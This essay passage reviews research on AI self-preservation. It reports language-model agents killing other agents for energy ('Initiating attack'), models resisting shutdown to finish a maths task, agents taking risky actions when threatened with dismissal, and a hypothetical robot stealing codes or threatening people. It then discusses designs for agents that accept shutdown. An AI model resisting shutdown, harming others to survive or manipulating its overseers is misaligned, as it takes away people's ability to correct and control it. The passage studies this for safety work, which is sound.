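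Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar effect in a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. The agent's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death, and proves that the agent then behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. If the agent knows how its environment works, it avoids certain death when its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it when they are all negative.

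Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can reverse the agent's preference between dying and surviving. In the earlier example, adding 3 per step would turn a penalty of 2 into a reward of 1, and living forever would be worth 10. A designer who adds a survival bonus to make a homeostatic agent last longer therefore also gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

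Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard because an agent would destroy itself once it was able to. Nobody would have to define a dangerous level of intelligence in advance. They concede that a suicidal agent would be a risk too, since it might, for instance, threaten people to make them shut it down, and that it would be difficult to give the agent a safe way to destroy itself.

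They also show that an agent that learns during a single life can become overconfident. It never observes its own death, so each danger it survives makes the world seem safer. Suppose it starts by assuming that the world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving ten steps, it assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 74%, to the world being safe. Yoshida's simulated animals could avoid this problem because their training continued after each death, but a robot that learned only from its own single life could not.

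### Survival behaviour in language models

Language models sometimes act to stay alive in simulations even without training on a homeostatic reward. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having them control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The setup is based on Sugarscape, an earlier simulation of agents that compete for resources. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays still and 2 when it moves, and an energy source supplies 50. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The models aren't told to survive, but they are told that an agent will "die" if its energy falls below zero.

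In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more available on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent messaged its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

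The experimenters then added a sentence telling the models they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The experimenters suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the drop would also be expected if the model were continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

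In another test, experimenters told agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. The experimenters then put poison in the way and warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal. Compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Those three made only about half as much progress as on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that turned back could not have reached it either.

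The experimenters think the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing. They saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder words for killing, but a stronger test would also describe running out of energy without mentioning death. The claim that larger models are more aggressive is weak, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. In another environment, GPT-4.1-mini's agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o's kept exploring. GPT-4.1-mini's agents behaved somewhat like an agent at its set point, although they weren't rewarded for doing so.

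In other experiments, researchers threaten models with shutdown or dismissal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the experimenters warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued the task in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

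Like the chess robot, the models may have resisted shutdown to finish their task. They may also have misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a follow-up in which three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad therefore regards the original result as weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown when a request and its reasons were clear.

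*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models as company agents that faced dismissal if the company kept losing money, and found that they may take risky actions under this pressure. As a remedy, it proposes finding and adjusting a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies and rates their evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. One tested 16 models in scenarios where a harmful act was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem the scenario posed. Neither study looked for slower strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

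### Designing a homeostatic agent that accepts shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad explains Thornley's proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens when it is. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button, apart from the results. A designer who relies only on rewards for outcomes therefore has to make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

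The delivery robot shows how hard this is. It has a drive of 9, and carrying on is worth about 7.3. Its incentive depends on how the program treats shutdown under the drive-reduction reward:

| Treatment of shutdown | Reward for shutting down now | What the robot gains by doing |
|---|---|---|
| The drive stays at 9 | 0 | Preventing shutdown |
| Shutdown counts as no deviation, so the drive falls to 0 | 9 | Causing shutdown |
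| The program pays what the robot would have earned by carrying on | 7.3 | Neither |

If shutdown counts as zero deviation, even a robot with a low battery won't resist being switched off. But a robot far from its charger could gain by abandoning its parcels and blocking a corridor until someone switched it off. Giving the robot the reward it would have received had it stayed on removes the incentives both to resist shutdown and to seek it, provided the estimate of that reward is accurate. If the robot expects more reward from staying on than the program gives it for shutting down, it will still resist. A robot that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to repair a broken off switch, and Soares and colleagues included such repairs among the requirements for an agent that accepts correction.

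Operators could instead control the set points. If the robot's charge is 10% and its set point is 70%, they could lower the set point to 10% before switching it off. The robot would then have no deficit to correct and little reason to resist the shutdown. But as with Pihlakas's paperclip targets, the robot may resist the change in set point or try to cause it. Using the same set point to calculate the drive before and after each step would remove the reward for causing it. An intruder who gained access to the set points could still make the robot work until it broke down.

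A designer could also give the robot needs that only people can meet. For example, its charger might require a code that a person renews every day. If the off switch failed, people could stop the robot by withholding the code, and the robot would have a reason to keep them alive and willing to help. The Sugarscape experimenters hope for a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which AI that follows society's values receives the resources it needs to survive.

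This dependence could also lead the robot to threaten or deceive people. With a drive based on squared distance, each unit of charge brings more reward as the battery runs down, so the robot's incentive to steal the code would be strongest when people were trying to stop it. In the two-agent Sugarscape test, GPT-4o usually killed the other agent, which had the only available energy. Adding the needs of the people with the code to the robot's own drive might discourage such behavior, but the robot's safety would then depend on how well it estimated those needs.

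Another approach is to train agents not to prefer longer runs to shorter ones. Thorstad describes grid-world experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Training rewards them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, and for choosing randomly between the available run lengths. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. The agent chooses each length about half the time, even if the extra three steps would let it collect far more coins.

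Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much for safety. The sacrifice would be especially large for a robot that has to maintain itself, because charging its battery makes its run longer. If the robot treated a flat battery like any other way for a run to end, it might let itself run out of power half the time. The designer would have to make it indifferent to being switched off but not to breaking down.

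Thorstad also argues that Thornley's proof leaves out the effect of a request. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner asks. An agent that cares about people's preferences could likewise take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. But a purely homeostatic robot has no such reason to comply, because the request doesn't change its charge or motor temperature. Its designer would have to add a goal or rule about what people want.

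Man and Damasio's self-preserving agent would also need such a rule, which would have to override the agent's meta-goal whenever the two conflicted. An instruction alone may not be enough. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, a prompt giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.
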